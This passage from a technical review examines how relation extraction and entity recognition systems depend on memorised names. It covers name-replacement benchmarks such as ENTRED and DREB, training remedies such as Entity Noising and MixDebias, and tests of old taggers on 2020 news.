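The "Located in" results are weaker evidence, because swapping the names does not always change what the sentence implies. One test sentence begins "MILAN, Italy", and most readers would still understand the swapped version, "Italy, MILAN", to mean that Milan is in Italy. In another swapped sentence, fallen tree limbs in Indiana cut off power in parts of Indianapolis. All four systems extracted (Indianapolis, Located in, Indiana), which is a sensible reading, but the test counted it as an error.

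### Replacing every name

Lee and colleagues replaced all the names in the test triples of NYT and WebNLG. They found substitutes in one of three ways, depending on the name:

- For a single word in the language model's vocabulary, they hid the word and let the model suggest others that fit the sentence.
- For a single word that the model splits into pieces, they took words with similar GloVe representations.
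- For a name of several words, the language model replaced one word at a time.

One altered WebNLG sentence says that Monolith was the architect of Trinity in Miami. In the original, Populous was the architect of 3Arena in Dublin.

They made four versions of each test set: one where both the subjects and the objects occur in the training part, one where only the subjects do, one where only the objects do, and one where neither do. Together these contain 20,000 sentences for NYT and 2,812 for WebNLG. Two names that each occur in the training part can still form a new triple. About 48% of the altered NYT triples are unseen, 46% partially seen and 6% entirely seen. The shares for WebNLG are 47%, 36% and 17%.

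| Dataset and system | Original F1 | Altered precision | Altered recall | Altered F1 | F1 expected from novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYT: CasRel | 90.1% | 39.6% | 22.4% | 28.6% | 55% |
| NYT: TPLinker | 92.4% | 44.5% | 22.6% | 30.0% | 58% |
| NYT: PRGC | 89.1% | 37.2% | 25.4% | 30.2% | 56% |
| WebNLG: CasRel | 88.3% | 66.9% | 32.1% | 43.4% | 54% |
| WebNLG: TPLinker | 89.0% | 69.6% | 39.1% | 50.1% | 54% |
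| WebNLG: PRGC | 88.0% | 67.5% | 42.0% | 51.8% | 44% |

The last column roughly estimates how the systems would score if the altered triples were new but otherwise ordinary. It weights each system's type F1 on the rearranged datasets by the mix of triples in the altered test set. On WebNLG, the altered scores average 48% and the expected scores 51%, so novelty alone could explain the fall. On NYT, the altered scores are only about half the expected ones.

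NYT's automatic labels probably explain part of the difference. When a sentence does not state its labelled relation, replacing the names removes the only clue to it. But even if 31% of the labels are wrong, as in Riedel and colleagues' sample, an F1 of about 82% is still possible, so wrong labels alone cannot account for scores near 30%. Unsuitable substitutes may also have lowered the scores, as Lee and colleagues report no human check of the altered sentences.

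Their scores also don't show whether a system failed to recognise a name or to link two names it had found. Named entity recognition has its own replacement tests, such as *Entity-Switched Datasets* (2020), which puts names from various countries into existing sentences. In Taillé and colleagues' experiment, the systems found names in the swapped "Kill" sentences as well as before, with F1 between 90% and 93%. Errors in finding names therefore cannot explain the drop there. On "Located in", PURE's F1 for names fell by five points, so such errors may have contributed a little.

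### Tests that supply the two names

Errors in finding names disappear if the dataset marks both names and the system only has to choose the relation. The usual dataset for such tests is TACRED, which has about 106,000 examples and 42 labels, including "no relation". Its names reveal a lot about the relation. Wang, Hooi and colleagues (2023) counted only 420 different subject names in the 15,509 examples of TACRED's test set in *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?* One of them, "ShopperTrak", occurs 270 times.

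In one study, researchers replaced the people and organisations in test sentences with random names of the same type, drawn from a Wikipedia list of about 902,000 people and 25,000 organisations. If the system still gave the right answer, they changed the names again, up to 200 times. The F1 of LUKE, a language model pre-trained on entities as well as words, fell from 72.7% to 45.0%. The F1 of IRE, which adds markers for the names and their types, fell from 74.6% to 49.3%.

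These are close to worst-case scores. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of error each time the names change, independently of the other attempts. The chance of at least one error in 200 attempts is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. A system that is almost always right on random new names could therefore fail this test on most sentences.

The drops were much smaller in later tests. The altered sentences are available as a fixed test set called ENTRED. In *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2023) tested RoBERTa and got 62.3% on ENTRED, compared with 71.1% on the original TACRED. The names in ENTRED were not chosen to make RoBERTa fail. The two scores are not fully comparable because ENTRED leaves out a fifth of the test examples, mainly ones with wrongly marked names.

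*A Variational Approach for Mitigating Entity Bias in Relation Extraction* (Mensah, Kochkina and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of replacement on TACRED and two specialised datasets. Scores barely fell on REFinD, which covers finance, possibly because many of its examples link a person to a job title, and the job title still indicates the relation when only the person's name changes.

### DREB

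He, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Relation Extraction*, built a benchmark called DREB from TACRED and two corrected versions of it, TACREV and Re-TACRED. They wanted to break the link between names and relations without making the sentences unnatural. Their program has three main parts:

1. It replaces the names in a test sentence with names of the same type from Wikidata, a public database, producing several candidates.
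2. A small neural network that has learned to predict the relation from the two names alone measures how much each new pair gives away. The program prefers pairs that reveal little.
3. The language model GPT-2 calculates how predictable each candidate sentence is, and the program keeps the most natural one.

The measure in the last step is perplexity. For a sentence W of n words to which GPT-2 assigns probability P(W), it is:

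PPL(W) = P(W)^(−1/n)

A lower value means a more predictable sentence.

DREB chooses names with a separate network, whereas ENTRED changes names until the system under test fails. DREB also filters out unnatural sentences, which ENTRED's random replacement does not. An earlier test set kept only the examples that a system could not solve from the names alone. He et al. point out that this removed many "no relation" examples, so a system could raise its score just by predicting relations more readily. DREB keeps the original proportion of every relation.

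| Test and dataset | System | Original F1 | Altered F1 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated replacement: TACRED | LUKE | 72.7% | 45.0% | 27.7 |
| Mensah and colleagues: TACRED | LUKE | 71.1% | 63.8% | 7.3 |
| Mensah and colleagues: TACRED | RoBERTa | 70.8% | 61.5% | 9.3 |
| Mensah and colleagues: REFinD | LUKE | 75.0% | 73.4% | 1.6 |
| Mensah and colleagues: REFinD | RoBERTa | 75.1% | 72.7% | 2.4 |
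| Mensah and colleagues: BioRED (biomedical) | LUKE | 56.9% | 51.8% | 5.1 |
| Mensah and colleagues: BioRED (biomedical) | RoBERTa | 57.7% | 47.9% | 9.8 |
| DREB: TACRED | LUKE | 70.8% | 44.4% | 26.4 |
| DREB: TACRED | IRE | 71.3% | 50.9% | 20.3 |
| DREB: TACREV | LUKE | 80.2% | 50.6% | 29.6 |
| DREB: TACREV | IRE | 79.4% | 57.2% | 22.2 |
| DREB: Re-TACRED | LUKE | 88.9% | 39.4% | 49.5 |
| DREB: Re-TACRED | IRE | 87.4% | 46.3% | 41.2 |

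LUKE lost 7 points on TACRED in one test and 26 to 28 in the others, so the drop depends heavily on how researchers choose the new names. Of DREB's three datasets, Re-TACRED is the most thoroughly revised, and it has both systems' highest scores on the original sentences and their lowest on the altered ones.

### What the names contribute

A system can use names without remembering facts about them. For example, "Spokesman" is a job title, and "Ohio" can't be anyone's employer in the usual sense. To separate the effect of such clues from that of the surrounding words, Peng, Gao and colleagues trained and tested BERT on TACRED with different parts of the input removed (*Learning from Context or Names?*, 2020).

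| Input | F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole sentence with names | 68.3% |
| Sentence with names replaced by their types | 68.6% |
| Sentence with names replaced by "subject" and "object" markers | 57.0% |
| Names only | 46.6% |
| Types only | 27.7% |

Replacing names with their types did not lower the score, so the names probably helped BERT on the ordinary test mainly by indicating their types. The comparison slightly favours the types, because the dataset supplies them, whereas a model given the names has to infer them.

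A model can score 57.0% on TACRED without any names, yet LUKE, a stronger model, scored only 44.4% on DREB's version. If the altered sentences are sound, the new names must have led LUKE to wrong answers as well as removing useful clues. In one error from the repeated replacement test, for example, the new names were "American Association of University Women" and "Willingboro Chapter", and LUKE predicted that one was a member of the other, although the sentence stated no relation between them.

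In *Should We Rely on Entity Mentions for Relation Extraction?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) hid everything except the names from IRE, a trained relation extraction model. When the model had predicted a person's title, employer or origin, its prediction stayed the same more than half the time. The names were therefore often enough for the prediction, but this doesn't show that IRE had memorised them, because a job title leads to the same prediction for any person.

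### Odd sentences and false statements

Randomly replacing names can make sentences odd. In one TACRED example, a mother gives evidence about her daughter's death, and the two women are renamed Sanju Yadav and Matti Koistinen, although Matti is a Finnish man's name. In another, a staffing firm becomes "Yoruba Academy". A system might fail on such sentences because the names do not fit. *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (2026) raises the same problem when interpreting its experiments with replaced organisation names.

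Modarressi, Köksal and Schütze (2024), in *Consistent Document-Level Relation Extraction via Counterfactuals*, tried to limit this oddness by replacing names throughout whole Wikipedia passages with names that appear in similar relations and contexts. They checked 50 altered triples by hand and found 45 plausible, which puts the true rate between about 79% and 96%. When a model had extracted a triple correctly from an original passage, it extracted the altered version 68.6% of the time.

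They conclude that more than 30% of the model's correct output depends on entity and factual biases. This is too strong, because some of the altered triples were implausible and the measure counts only losses. Any change to a passage will change some borderline answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, but the measure leaves out triples that the model found only after the change. Reporting changes in both directions would show the net effect.

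However, oddness probably does not explain most of the large drops. After training on data that included replaced names, IRE scored 70.0% on DREB's TACRED sentences, close to its 72.0% on the originals. Most of the altered sentences must therefore still contain enough information to identify the relation.

Unaltered test sentences give similar evidence, and awkward substitutes cannot be the cause of errors in them. *Padārtha* (2026), a benchmark for named entity recognition in Classical Sanskrit, has 1,227 test mentions whose correct label differs from the most common one for that name. Models trained on the dataset gave 27% to 33% of these mentions a wrong label, at least as many as they labelled correctly.

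The altered sentences are also often false, and a system could have good reason to reject the claim that Lincoln killed Booth. Lee and colleagues reply that an extractor should report what the text says, whether or not it is true. They recommend a separate check before anyone adds the triple to a knowledge graph. Separating the two tasks makes sense, because an extractor that changes claims to match memorised facts will also reject true reports that something has changed. But scores on altered sentences still don't predict everyday performance. Most sentences in newspapers and encyclopedias do not reverse well-known facts, and memorised facts will often help with them.

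Some tests avoid false statements. *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps 5,457 true sentences as they are and labels the relation in both directions. For example, the relation between a parent and their child is labelled "parent" in one direction and "child" in the other. This tests whether a model can follow the direction of a relation, but the model could still get both answers from memory.

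### Facts learned in pretraining

Most of these systems build on language models such as BERT, whose pretraining text includes Wikipedia's account of Booth killing Lincoln. Taillé and colleagues acknowledge that the false triple may come from the language model rather than from CoNLL04's training set. If so, removing the overlap between training and test data would not prevent the error.

A model's score can also fall without the model recalling any particular fact. For *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,200 questions about 100 Wikipedia passages and made ten fictitious versions of each passage. They replaced names, dates and numbers with invented ones, checked online that the new names did not exist, and kept the numbers consistent with each other. All nine language models did worse on the reasoning questions when the passages were fictitious, but rarely answered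 with the original fact.

Some of their questions only require copying an answer from the passage, which is closer to extraction. On these, GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, lost 7.0 points when the replacement changed the answer, but only 2.2 points, within the margin of error, when the answer stayed the same. The model may therefore have had more trouble giving an unfamiliar answer than reading an unfamiliar passage. This differs from the "Kill" results, in which most systems often returned the remembered triple, so researchers should record which wrong answer a system gives as well as how often it is wrong.

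Removing the names completely is a poor control because it removes useful information along with the memorised associations. Wang, Mo and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on sentences whose names suggested a different relation from the one stated. With names replaced by undefined placeholders, the model never returned the relation the original names suggested. But its F1 was only 37.9%, compared with 71.8% when the prompt explained each placeholder with a few similar names.

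A better control would keep the wording fixed and vary where the model could have met the fact. Suppose CoNLL04's training part contains the Booth triple but does not mention Gavrilo Princip, who killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914. The test could include these three sentences:

| Test sentence | Labelled training data | Pretraining text |
|---|---|---|
| Lincoln assassinated Booth. | Contains the reverse | Contains the reverse |
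| Franz Ferdinand assassinated Princip. | Contains neither name | Contains the reverse |
| Ivo Lang assassinated Tom Beck. | Contains neither name | Contains neither name |

If a system reverses the Lincoln sentence more often than the Franz Ferdinand one, the labelled training data is probably responsible. If it reverses the Franz Ferdinand sentence more often than the one with invented names, pretraining is the likely cause. Errors on the invented names would suggest that the system has trouble with unfamiliar names or with the wording. Adding the true sentence "Princip assassinated Franz Ferdinand" would show how much a sentence's falsehood affects the results when the names stay the same. A test would need many pairs of each kind, and the real people should be about equally famous, because Lincoln's name may have appeared far more often than Princip's in a model's training data.

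## Changing the training data to find what causes memorisation

Researchers can test whether a model's memorised links come from the labelled training data by changing that data, retraining the model and scoring it again. They can use the same method to test whether repeated facts make a model worse at extracting new ones, and whether a change in training can prevent that.

### Why comparing seen and unseen items is not enough

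Seen facts are often common ones that may be easier anyway, so to show that training on a fact raised the score, researchers need to know how the model would have done without it. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, define memorisation in these terms, as the causal effect of training on an item on the model's ability to predict that item:

memorisation of x = performance on x after training with x − performance on x after training without x

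No single model can supply both terms. One solution is to train many models on random subsets of the data, then compare the average accuracy on x of models trained with x and models trained without it. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates this version of the definition. This version measures how strongly a type of model tends to memorise x, not what one trained model has stored.

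Researchers can measure memorisation without retraining if chance alone decides which items go into training. Lesci and colleagues show that the average difference between training items and held-out items is then an unbiased estimate of memorisation. A random split of NYT assigns sentences by chance, but a fact that occurs in fifty sentences is almost certain to appear in training. Researchers could look only at facts that occur in exactly two sentences, because if one sentence is in the test part, chance decides whether the other is in training. But NYT's test part has only 132 distinct unseen triples in total, so the comparison would depend on very few facts, and in practice researchers have to change the training data.

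*Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) studies programs that rate image captions rather than extraction systems, but it includes the controls that Lee and colleagues' deletion experiment lacked. Its benchmark contains duplicated samples. After three passes through the original training data, one program's rank correlation on the duplicated test samples was 36.6 (on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement). Retraining without the duplicates lowered it to 28.9. Removing random samples instead gave 36.2, and removing a matched set gave 35.9, so having less data did not cause the drop. On all other test samples, the correlation stayed between 57.0 and 57.2 in all four versions.

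### Replacing names with random strings

The captioning result shows that a repeated item can raise the score on its own copy in the test set. In *A Rigorous Study on Named Entity Recognition*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2020) examined whether repeated names also affect how well a model recognises new ones. They used ACE2005, where 58.4% of test mentions also occur in training. ACE2005 labels pronouns and common nouns as well as names. This matters because, in a dataset that labels only names, a model could not tell a labelled "Putin" from an unlabelled "the president" once random strings had replaced both.

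Lin and colleagues trained the same BERT-based system on three versions of the data, changing the training and test text in the same way each time:

- **Original:** the text is unchanged.
- **Name permutation:** each name gets one fixed random string. For example, "Putin" becomes "the united" in every sentence.
- **Mention permutation:** each mention gets a fresh random string. "Putin" becomes "the united" in one sentence and "which girl" in another.

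Name permutation removes clues inside the names, such as "Street" at the end of a place name, but keeps the repetition. Mention permutation removes both. In the table, a known mention is one whose wording also occurs as a mention in the training part.

| Version | Overall F1 | Known mentions: precision / recall | New mentions: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.76% | 83.37% / 89.08% | 72.97% / 79.11% |
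| Name permutation | 62.28% | 82.47% / 76.31% | 38.29% / 46.72% |
| Mention permutation | 51.58% | almost none left | 49.40% / 54.01% |

With fixed strings, precision on known mentions hardly changed. Nothing in a string like "the united" suggests a person, so the system must have relied heavily on stored strings. On new mentions, where it could use neither a stored string nor clues inside the name, precision fell by almost half.

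Fresh strings lowered the overall score again, because the system could extract almost nothing from memory. But on new mentions, precision was 11 points higher and recall 7 points higher than with fixed strings.

This is probably because a model learns from its remaining errors. If "the united" always refers to a person, memorising that string corrects the errors in every sentence that contains it. The model then gains little from learning that whoever "will face re-election" is probably a person. If every string occurs only once, memorising one helps with a single sentence, while the re-election pattern helps with many. Repeated names would therefore make a model less likely to learn to use context, and it would do worse on new names.

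Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021) criticise random replacements in *Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition*. They argue that the name is sometimes the only clue to its type, as in "James won the league", and that artificial word sequences differ from the text on which BERT was pretrained. These problems probably lower the scores in both permuted versions, but they do not easily explain why fresh strings gave better results than fixed ones.

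A bigger weakness is that the two scores cover different mentions. With fixed strings, the new mentions are the 42% whose original wording was absent from training, while with fresh strings they are nearly all mentions, including frequent words such as pronouns, whose context may make them easier to recognise. If recall on the original 42% stayed at 46.7%, an overall recall of 54.0% would require a recall of (54.0 − 0.416 × 46.7) / 0.584 = 59% on the rest, which is quite possible. The system might therefore have become no better at recognising those 42%.

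Separate results for each entity type count slightly against this explanation. Precision on new mentions rose from 46.9% to 58.0% for people and from 18.6% to 32.9% for countries, cities and similar places, so a different mix of types cannot account for the whole rise. But each type contains both names and common words. Researchers could settle the question by taking the system trained on fresh strings and scoring it on only the original 42%.

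### Few or many repeated triples

Gan and colleagues tested the effect of repetition on triple extraction without changing any text. They selected a subset of each benchmark's training set that contained every distinct triple with as little repetition as possible. They also drew three random subsets of the same size and trained three systems on each subset. They scored the systems only on test sentences whose triples were all absent from the full training set, which left 582 sentences in NYT and 60 in WebNLG.

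| Training subset | Sentences | Average occurrences per triple | SPN | BiRTE | UniRel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYT, low repetition | 11,925 | 1.1 | 65.4% | 65.8% | 65.1% |
| NYT, random (average of three) | 11,925 | 3.0 | 61.5% | 61.3% | 59.3% |
| WebNLG, low repetition | 1,463 | 1.4 | 53.4% | 56.7% | 56.9% |
| WebNLG, random (average of three) | 1,463 | 2.3 | 45.1% | 42.4% | 47.6% |

All three systems had a higher F1 on new triples after training on the low-repetition subset, by 4 to 6 points on NYT and 8 to 14 on WebNLG. Results from the random subsets differed by at most 1.6 points for any system, so an unlucky draw probably does not explain the difference. The WebNLG figures are still uncertain because all three systems were tested on the same 60 sentences.

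Gan and colleagues conclude that repetition significantly impaired the systems' ability to generalise. But the low-repetition subset also contains more distinct triples than the random subsets, roughly 2.7 times as many in NYT and 1.7 times as many in WebNLG if the sentences in each subset have about the same number of triples. This makes a new test triple more likely to share a relation and a name with a training triple. The low-repetition subset also has a larger share of rare facts, which may make it more like the new test sentences. Any of these differences could have raised the scores even if repetition did no harm.

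To separate repetition from variety, researchers would need at least three training sets. The example below assumes one triple per sentence.

| Training set | Sentences | Distinct triples |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| B | 12,000 | 6,000, each in two sentences |
| C | 12,000 | 12,000 |

Gan and colleagues compared sets like B and C and showed that a sentence with a new fact is more useful than another sentence with an old one. To find out whether repetition does harm, researchers would have to compare A with B. Lower scores on new triples with B would mean that the extra sentences had made the system worse. If the scores were higher, repeated facts would merely be less useful than new ones.

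Lin and colleagues' permutation experiment has the same problem, because fresh strings both add variety and remove repetition. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) isolates the harm from duplication while controlling for dataset size, but it studies exact copies in pretraining text. Repeated facts in NYT and WebNLG often appear in different sentences, which can teach a model new ways of stating a relation.

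Another experiment by Lin and colleagues suggests that variety in names matters more than variety in sentences. They kept only some of ACE2005's training sentences, duplicated them, and replaced the names in the copies with names of the same type from the full training set. For people, organisations and geopolitical entities, using more than 30% of the original sentences did not significantly improve performance.

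### Entity Noising

If repeated names discourage the use of context, making names unreliable during training should encourage it. Lee and colleagues tried this with a method called Entity Noising, which is similar to mention permutation but alters only a small share of the training examples. For each training sentence, it works as follows:

1. With a probability of 10% for NYT or 5% for WebNLG, choose the sentence for alteration. Otherwise, use it unchanged.
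2. For each entity in a chosen sentence, count the word pieces into which BERT divides it.
3. Keep that length with a probability of 40%, or make it one piece shorter or longer with a probability of 30% each. This stops the model from memorising the length.
4. Replace the entity with a random string of the chosen length, and keep the relation label.

A sentence about James teaching at MIT in Cambridge might become one about "knifeolin" teaching at "untoviescts" in "feed28oping". The model can still learn the relations from "teaches at" and "located in", but not from the names.

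The table shows the change in F1, in percentage points, when Lee and colleagues added Entity Noising to three systems. The last column is for their test sentences with replaced names.

| Dataset and system | Original, all | Original, unseen | Rearranged, all | Rearranged, unseen | Replaced names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYT: CasRel | 0.0 | −0.6 | −0.8 | +1.7 | +13.6 |
| NYT: TPLinker | −0.4 | +4.1 | −0.2 | +0.4 | +12.9 |
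| NYT: PRGC | −0.2 | +6.7 | −0.4 | +1.1 | +6.2 |
| WebNLG: CasRel | −0.5 | +8.3 | −1.1 | +4.3 | +17.5 |
| WebNLG: TPLinker | −0.7 | +15.4 | +0.6 | +6.4 | +12.9 |
| WebNLG: PRGC | −1.5 | +5.5 | +3.4 | +6.1 | +10.2 |

The gains on replaced names are large, but the test closely resembles the altered training sentences, since both put unexpected names into otherwise ordinary text. On NYT, the gains barely carried over to real sentences with new facts. Scores on unseen triples in the rearranged set rose by about 1 point on average, which is within the margin of error, and overall scores fell slightly. Scores on partially seen triples, which make up two-thirds of that set, did not improve.

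The results on rearranged WebNLG are better, with an average gain of 5.6 points on unseen triples. Each system's gain is within the margin of error, but all three systems improved. The gains on unseen triples in the original test parts are weaker evidence, because those parts contain so few unseen triples.

The deletion experiments show a similar contrast. Across three systems and three levels of deletion, Entity Noising raised F1 on unseen triples by an average of 0.9 points on NYT and 4.0 on WebNLG. Individual results ranged from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 11.3.

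Wrong labels may explain why the method helped so little on NYT. When a sentence does not state its labelled relation, replacing the names in training leaves the model to fit a label that nothing in the text supports. Such sentences should be much rarer in WebNLG, where the text was written by hand.

### MixDebias

He and colleagues developed MixDebias, a two-part training method, alongside their DREB benchmark. MixDebias is for datasets in which the two names are already marked.

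The first part makes a copy of each training sentence with different names of the same types, taken from elsewhere in the training data. The model predicts a probability for every relation in both versions, giving distributions P and P′. Training penalises differences between them:

L_swap = ½ [D(P‖P′) + D(P′‖P)]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Training therefore pushes the model towards giving the same answer for both sets of names.

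The second part gives less weight to training sentences that the model answers mainly from the names. It compares p, the probability the model gives to the correct relation from the whole sentence, with c, the probability it gives from the context alone:

L_weight = −(1 − (p − λc)) log p

Suppose p is 0.9 and λ is 0.2, the value that worked best. If the context alone gives c = 0.8, the weight on the logarithm is 1 − (0.9 − 0.16) = 0.26. If the context gives only c = 0.1, the weight is 0.12, so the sentence has less than half as much influence. The full training objective is L_weight + βL_swap, where β sets the strength of the swapping penalty.

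| Dataset and system | Ordinary test F1: before → after | DREB F1: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| TACRED: LUKE | 70.8% → 69.9% | 44.4% → 62.4% |
| TACRED: IRE | 71.3% → 72.0% | 50.9% → 70.0% |
| TACREV: LUKE | 80.2% → 80.9% | 50.6% → 72.9% |
| TACREV: IRE | 79.4% → 81.0% | 57.2% → 79.2% |
| Re-TACRED: LUKE | 88.9% → 88.0% | 39.4% → 77.7% |
| Re-TACRED: IRE | 87.4% → 87.3% | 46.3% → 82.2% |

MixDebias raised DREB scores by 18 to 38 points and lowered scores on the ordinary tests by at most 1 point. Two older methods that reduce the influence of easily guessed examples lowered ordinary scores much more. One of them, product of experts, lowered LUKE's ordinary score on TACREV by 11 points and raised its DREB score by only 1.4.

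Nearly all of the gain comes from the name swaps. Without them, LUKE scored 45.8% on DREB's version of TACRED, barely above its original 44.4%. Without the weighting, it still scored 62.1%. DREB also swaps names, but it takes the new ones from Wikidata, while MixDebias takes them from the training set. The results show that MixDebias makes a model less sensitive to such swaps. He and colleagues did not test it on a rearranged dataset or on fresh text, so it is unclear whether it helps with new facts in real sentences.

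A test with swapped names can also differ from real text in ways other than having new names. Meng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Document-Level Relation Extraction Models to Entity Name Variations*, replaced names throughout the documents of the Re-DocRED dataset. The share of mentions that also occur in training fell from 27% to 7%, but the median popularity score of the renamed entities also fell, from 81 to 13. Models may therefore have lost useful knowledge from pretraining as well as clues from the labelled data. Meng and colleagues propose a remedy similar to the swapping part of MixDebias. A gain from it on their altered test could come from coping better with either loss.

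### The variational method

Removing names from the training text altogether can do more harm than good. Mensah and colleagues tested two simple remedies on three datasets: hiding names and replacing them with other names. Both lowered the F1 of LUKE and RoBERTa on every test, ordinary or altered. Their own variational method, published in June 2025, blurs the names but keeps part of the original information.

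Inside the model, a list of numbers x represents each piece of text. For pieces that belong to a name, a small network calculates a mean μ and a spread σ. The method draws a random number ε from a standard normal distribution for each value and mixes the result with the original:

z = μ + εσ

x′ = (1 − β)x + βz

With β = 0.5, half of the new representation comes from the original name and half from the blurred version. All other words stay the same. Training also penalises the model when the distribution of z moves away from a standard normal distribution, which contains no information about the name. Training therefore favours keeping only the details of a name that help the model predict the relation.

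| Dataset and system | Ordinary test F1: before → after | Altered test F1: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| TACRED: LUKE | 71.1% → 70.4% | 63.8% → 66.5% |
| TACRED: RoBERTa | 70.8% → 70.7% | 61.5% → 67.2% |
| REFinD: LUKE | 75.0% → 75.4% | 73.4% → 74.8% |
| REFinD: RoBERTa | 75.1% → 75.4% | 72.7% → 74.4% |
| BioRED: LUKE | 56.9% → 61.2% | 51.8% → 58.7% |
| BioRED: RoBERTa | 57.7% → 63.0% | 47.9% → 52.5% |

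The largest drop in score on an ordinary test was 0.7 points, for LUKE on TACRED. The gains on altered tests are smaller than those of MixDebias, but the figures are not directly comparable, since DREB uses names chosen to reveal little about the relation. The variational method also never trains on swapped names, so its gains are less likely to come from training on the same kind of change.

The most encouraging result is that both systems gained 4 to 5 points on the ordinary BioRED test, which uses unaltered biomedical text. This suggests the method helps with more than strange names. However, Mensah and colleagues do not report separate scores for seen and unseen items, so the gain could come from either.

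### Which remedies help with new items

Among the training methods, Entity Noising has the most direct evidence of helping with new facts, though only on WebNLG. Luo and colleagues' system, which changes the model's design instead, scored higher on unseen triples than the best system with Entity Noising, by 5.4 points in rearranged NYT and 9.4 points in rearranged WebNLG. Because Entity Noising changes the training data rather than the model, the two approaches could be combined.

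So far, MixDebias has been shown to help only on tests with swapped names. There is some evidence that the variational method helps more widely, but none specific to new items. Both methods still need to be tested on new facts in unaltered sentences, which could be done with a rearranged version of TACRED.

To test named entity recognition, Ghaddar and colleagues collected 5,275 real sentences from Wikipedia. In each, a name has an unexpected type that the nearby words make clear, such as Obama as a city in Japan. When training BERT on CoNLL 2003, they added copies of sentences with the names hidden, added learned noise to the names' representations, and froze the lower half of BERT to preserve what it had learned about context in pretraining. With all three changes, F1 on the Wikipedia sentences rose from 75.6% to 89.7%, while the ordinary CoNLL score stayed at 92.8%. On a version of the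 CoNLL test with randomly exchanged names, F1 rose from 25.5% to 38.6%.

The gain on natural sentences shows that the method also helps outside an artificial test. But those sentences contain familiar-looking names whose usual type is misleading, which is a different problem from recognising a completely new name. Because the CoNLL score did not change, an ordinary leaderboard would give researchers no reason to adopt the method.

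More varied training data may be the simplest remedy. The gains that Gan and colleagues found on new triples were larger than those from Entity Noising on the rearranged sets, although the experiments used different systems and test sentences. A team labelling another thousand sentences should therefore favour those with facts not yet in its training data. This advice holds whether the benefit comes from less repetition or more variety.

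## Testing on later years, other datasets and new benchmarks

Tests that rearrange splits or alter sentences or training data reuse an existing dataset, so they keep its sources, period and most of its labels. Researchers can also test systems on text written after the dataset was collected. The most thorough test of this kind covers named entity recognition, and the systems did far better in it than the results on new triples would suggest.

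### Old taggers on news from 2020

In *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, Liu and Ritter (2022) tested more than 20 entity taggers trained on CoNLL-2003. Nearly all the original test articles are Reuters reports from 5 to 7 December 1996. Liu and Ritter built a new test set, CoNLL++, from Reuters reports published on the same three days in 2020. They matched the original number of words and labelled the names by hand. To keep their labelling consistent with the original, they mixed old test articles in with the new ones. Their labels for the old articles agreed with the originals at an F1 of 95.5%.

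| Tagger | F1 on 1996 news | F1 on 2020 news |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network with GloVe (BiLSTM-CRF) | 91.0% | 72.6% |
| Stanford | 88.3% | 76.6% |
| Recurrent network with ELMo | 92.4% | 87.1% |
| Flair | 92.5% | 87.3% |
| BERT-large | 91.8% | 89.9% |
| T5-large | 91.9% | 91.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 92.7% | 93.3% |
| LUKE | 94.3% | 95.3% |

Liu and Ritter looked for adaptive overfitting by comparing taggers' gains on the old and new tests rather than their absolute scores. Suppose one tagger scores 90% on the old test and 85% on the new one, and a later tagger scores 92% on the old test. If the two extra points are real, the later tagger should score about 87% on the new test. If one of those points arose only because researchers kept versions that happened to suit the old test, the later tagger should score about 86%. With many taggers, one can plot new scores against old ones and fit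 a line, whose slope is the number of points gained on the new test for each point gained on the old one. Adaptive overfitting pulls the slope below 1. If the new text is harder and all taggers lose the same number of points, the line is lower but its slope is unchanged, so this loss can be distinguished from adaptive overfitting.

The method comes from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), which built new test sets for image recognition. On one of them, the 13 best models each moved at most one place in the ranking.

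For the entity taggers, the slope was 2.73, so each extra point on 1996 news came with almost three extra points on 2020 news. Newer types of network do better on both, but that only partly explains the slope. It is about 2.3 among the eleven taggers in Liu and Ritter's main results that use the Transformer, the network design behind BERT and its successors, and about 2.8 among the other eight.

A threshold of 1 is correct only if the two tests are equally hard. On a test where taggers make twice as many errors, removing a fifth of the errors raises the score by twice as many points, so the slope could be above 1 even with moderate overfitting. The scores of RoBERTa-large and LUKE are therefore better evidence than the slope. If choosing models by their old test scores had inflated those scores, both taggers should have scored lower on the new test, but both scored higher.

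Liu and Ritter also re-split the 1996 data and retrained 17 taggers. Fifteen of them scored higher on the new test set than on the old one. Liu and Ritter used only one new split and acknowledge that it may have been easy. It probably was, because mixing the articles puts reports from the same three days in December into both the training and test sets. But the taggers that lost most on 2020 news did not do worse than the others on the new split. For example, ELMo's score rose by 1.6% and RoBERTa-large's by 0.4%.

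### Drift in the pretraining text

The passage of time, rather than overfitting, may have caused the losses on 2020 news. Liu and Ritter pretrained ELMo on news from 2016 to 2019 instead of 2007 to 2011 and left the CoNLL-2003 training data unchanged. Its F1 on 2020 news rose from 87.1% to 90.8%, which closed most of the gap between the old test and the 2020 news. The result for Flair is less clear. Its gap shrank from 5.2 points to 2.5, but more than half of the reduction came from a lower score on the old test.

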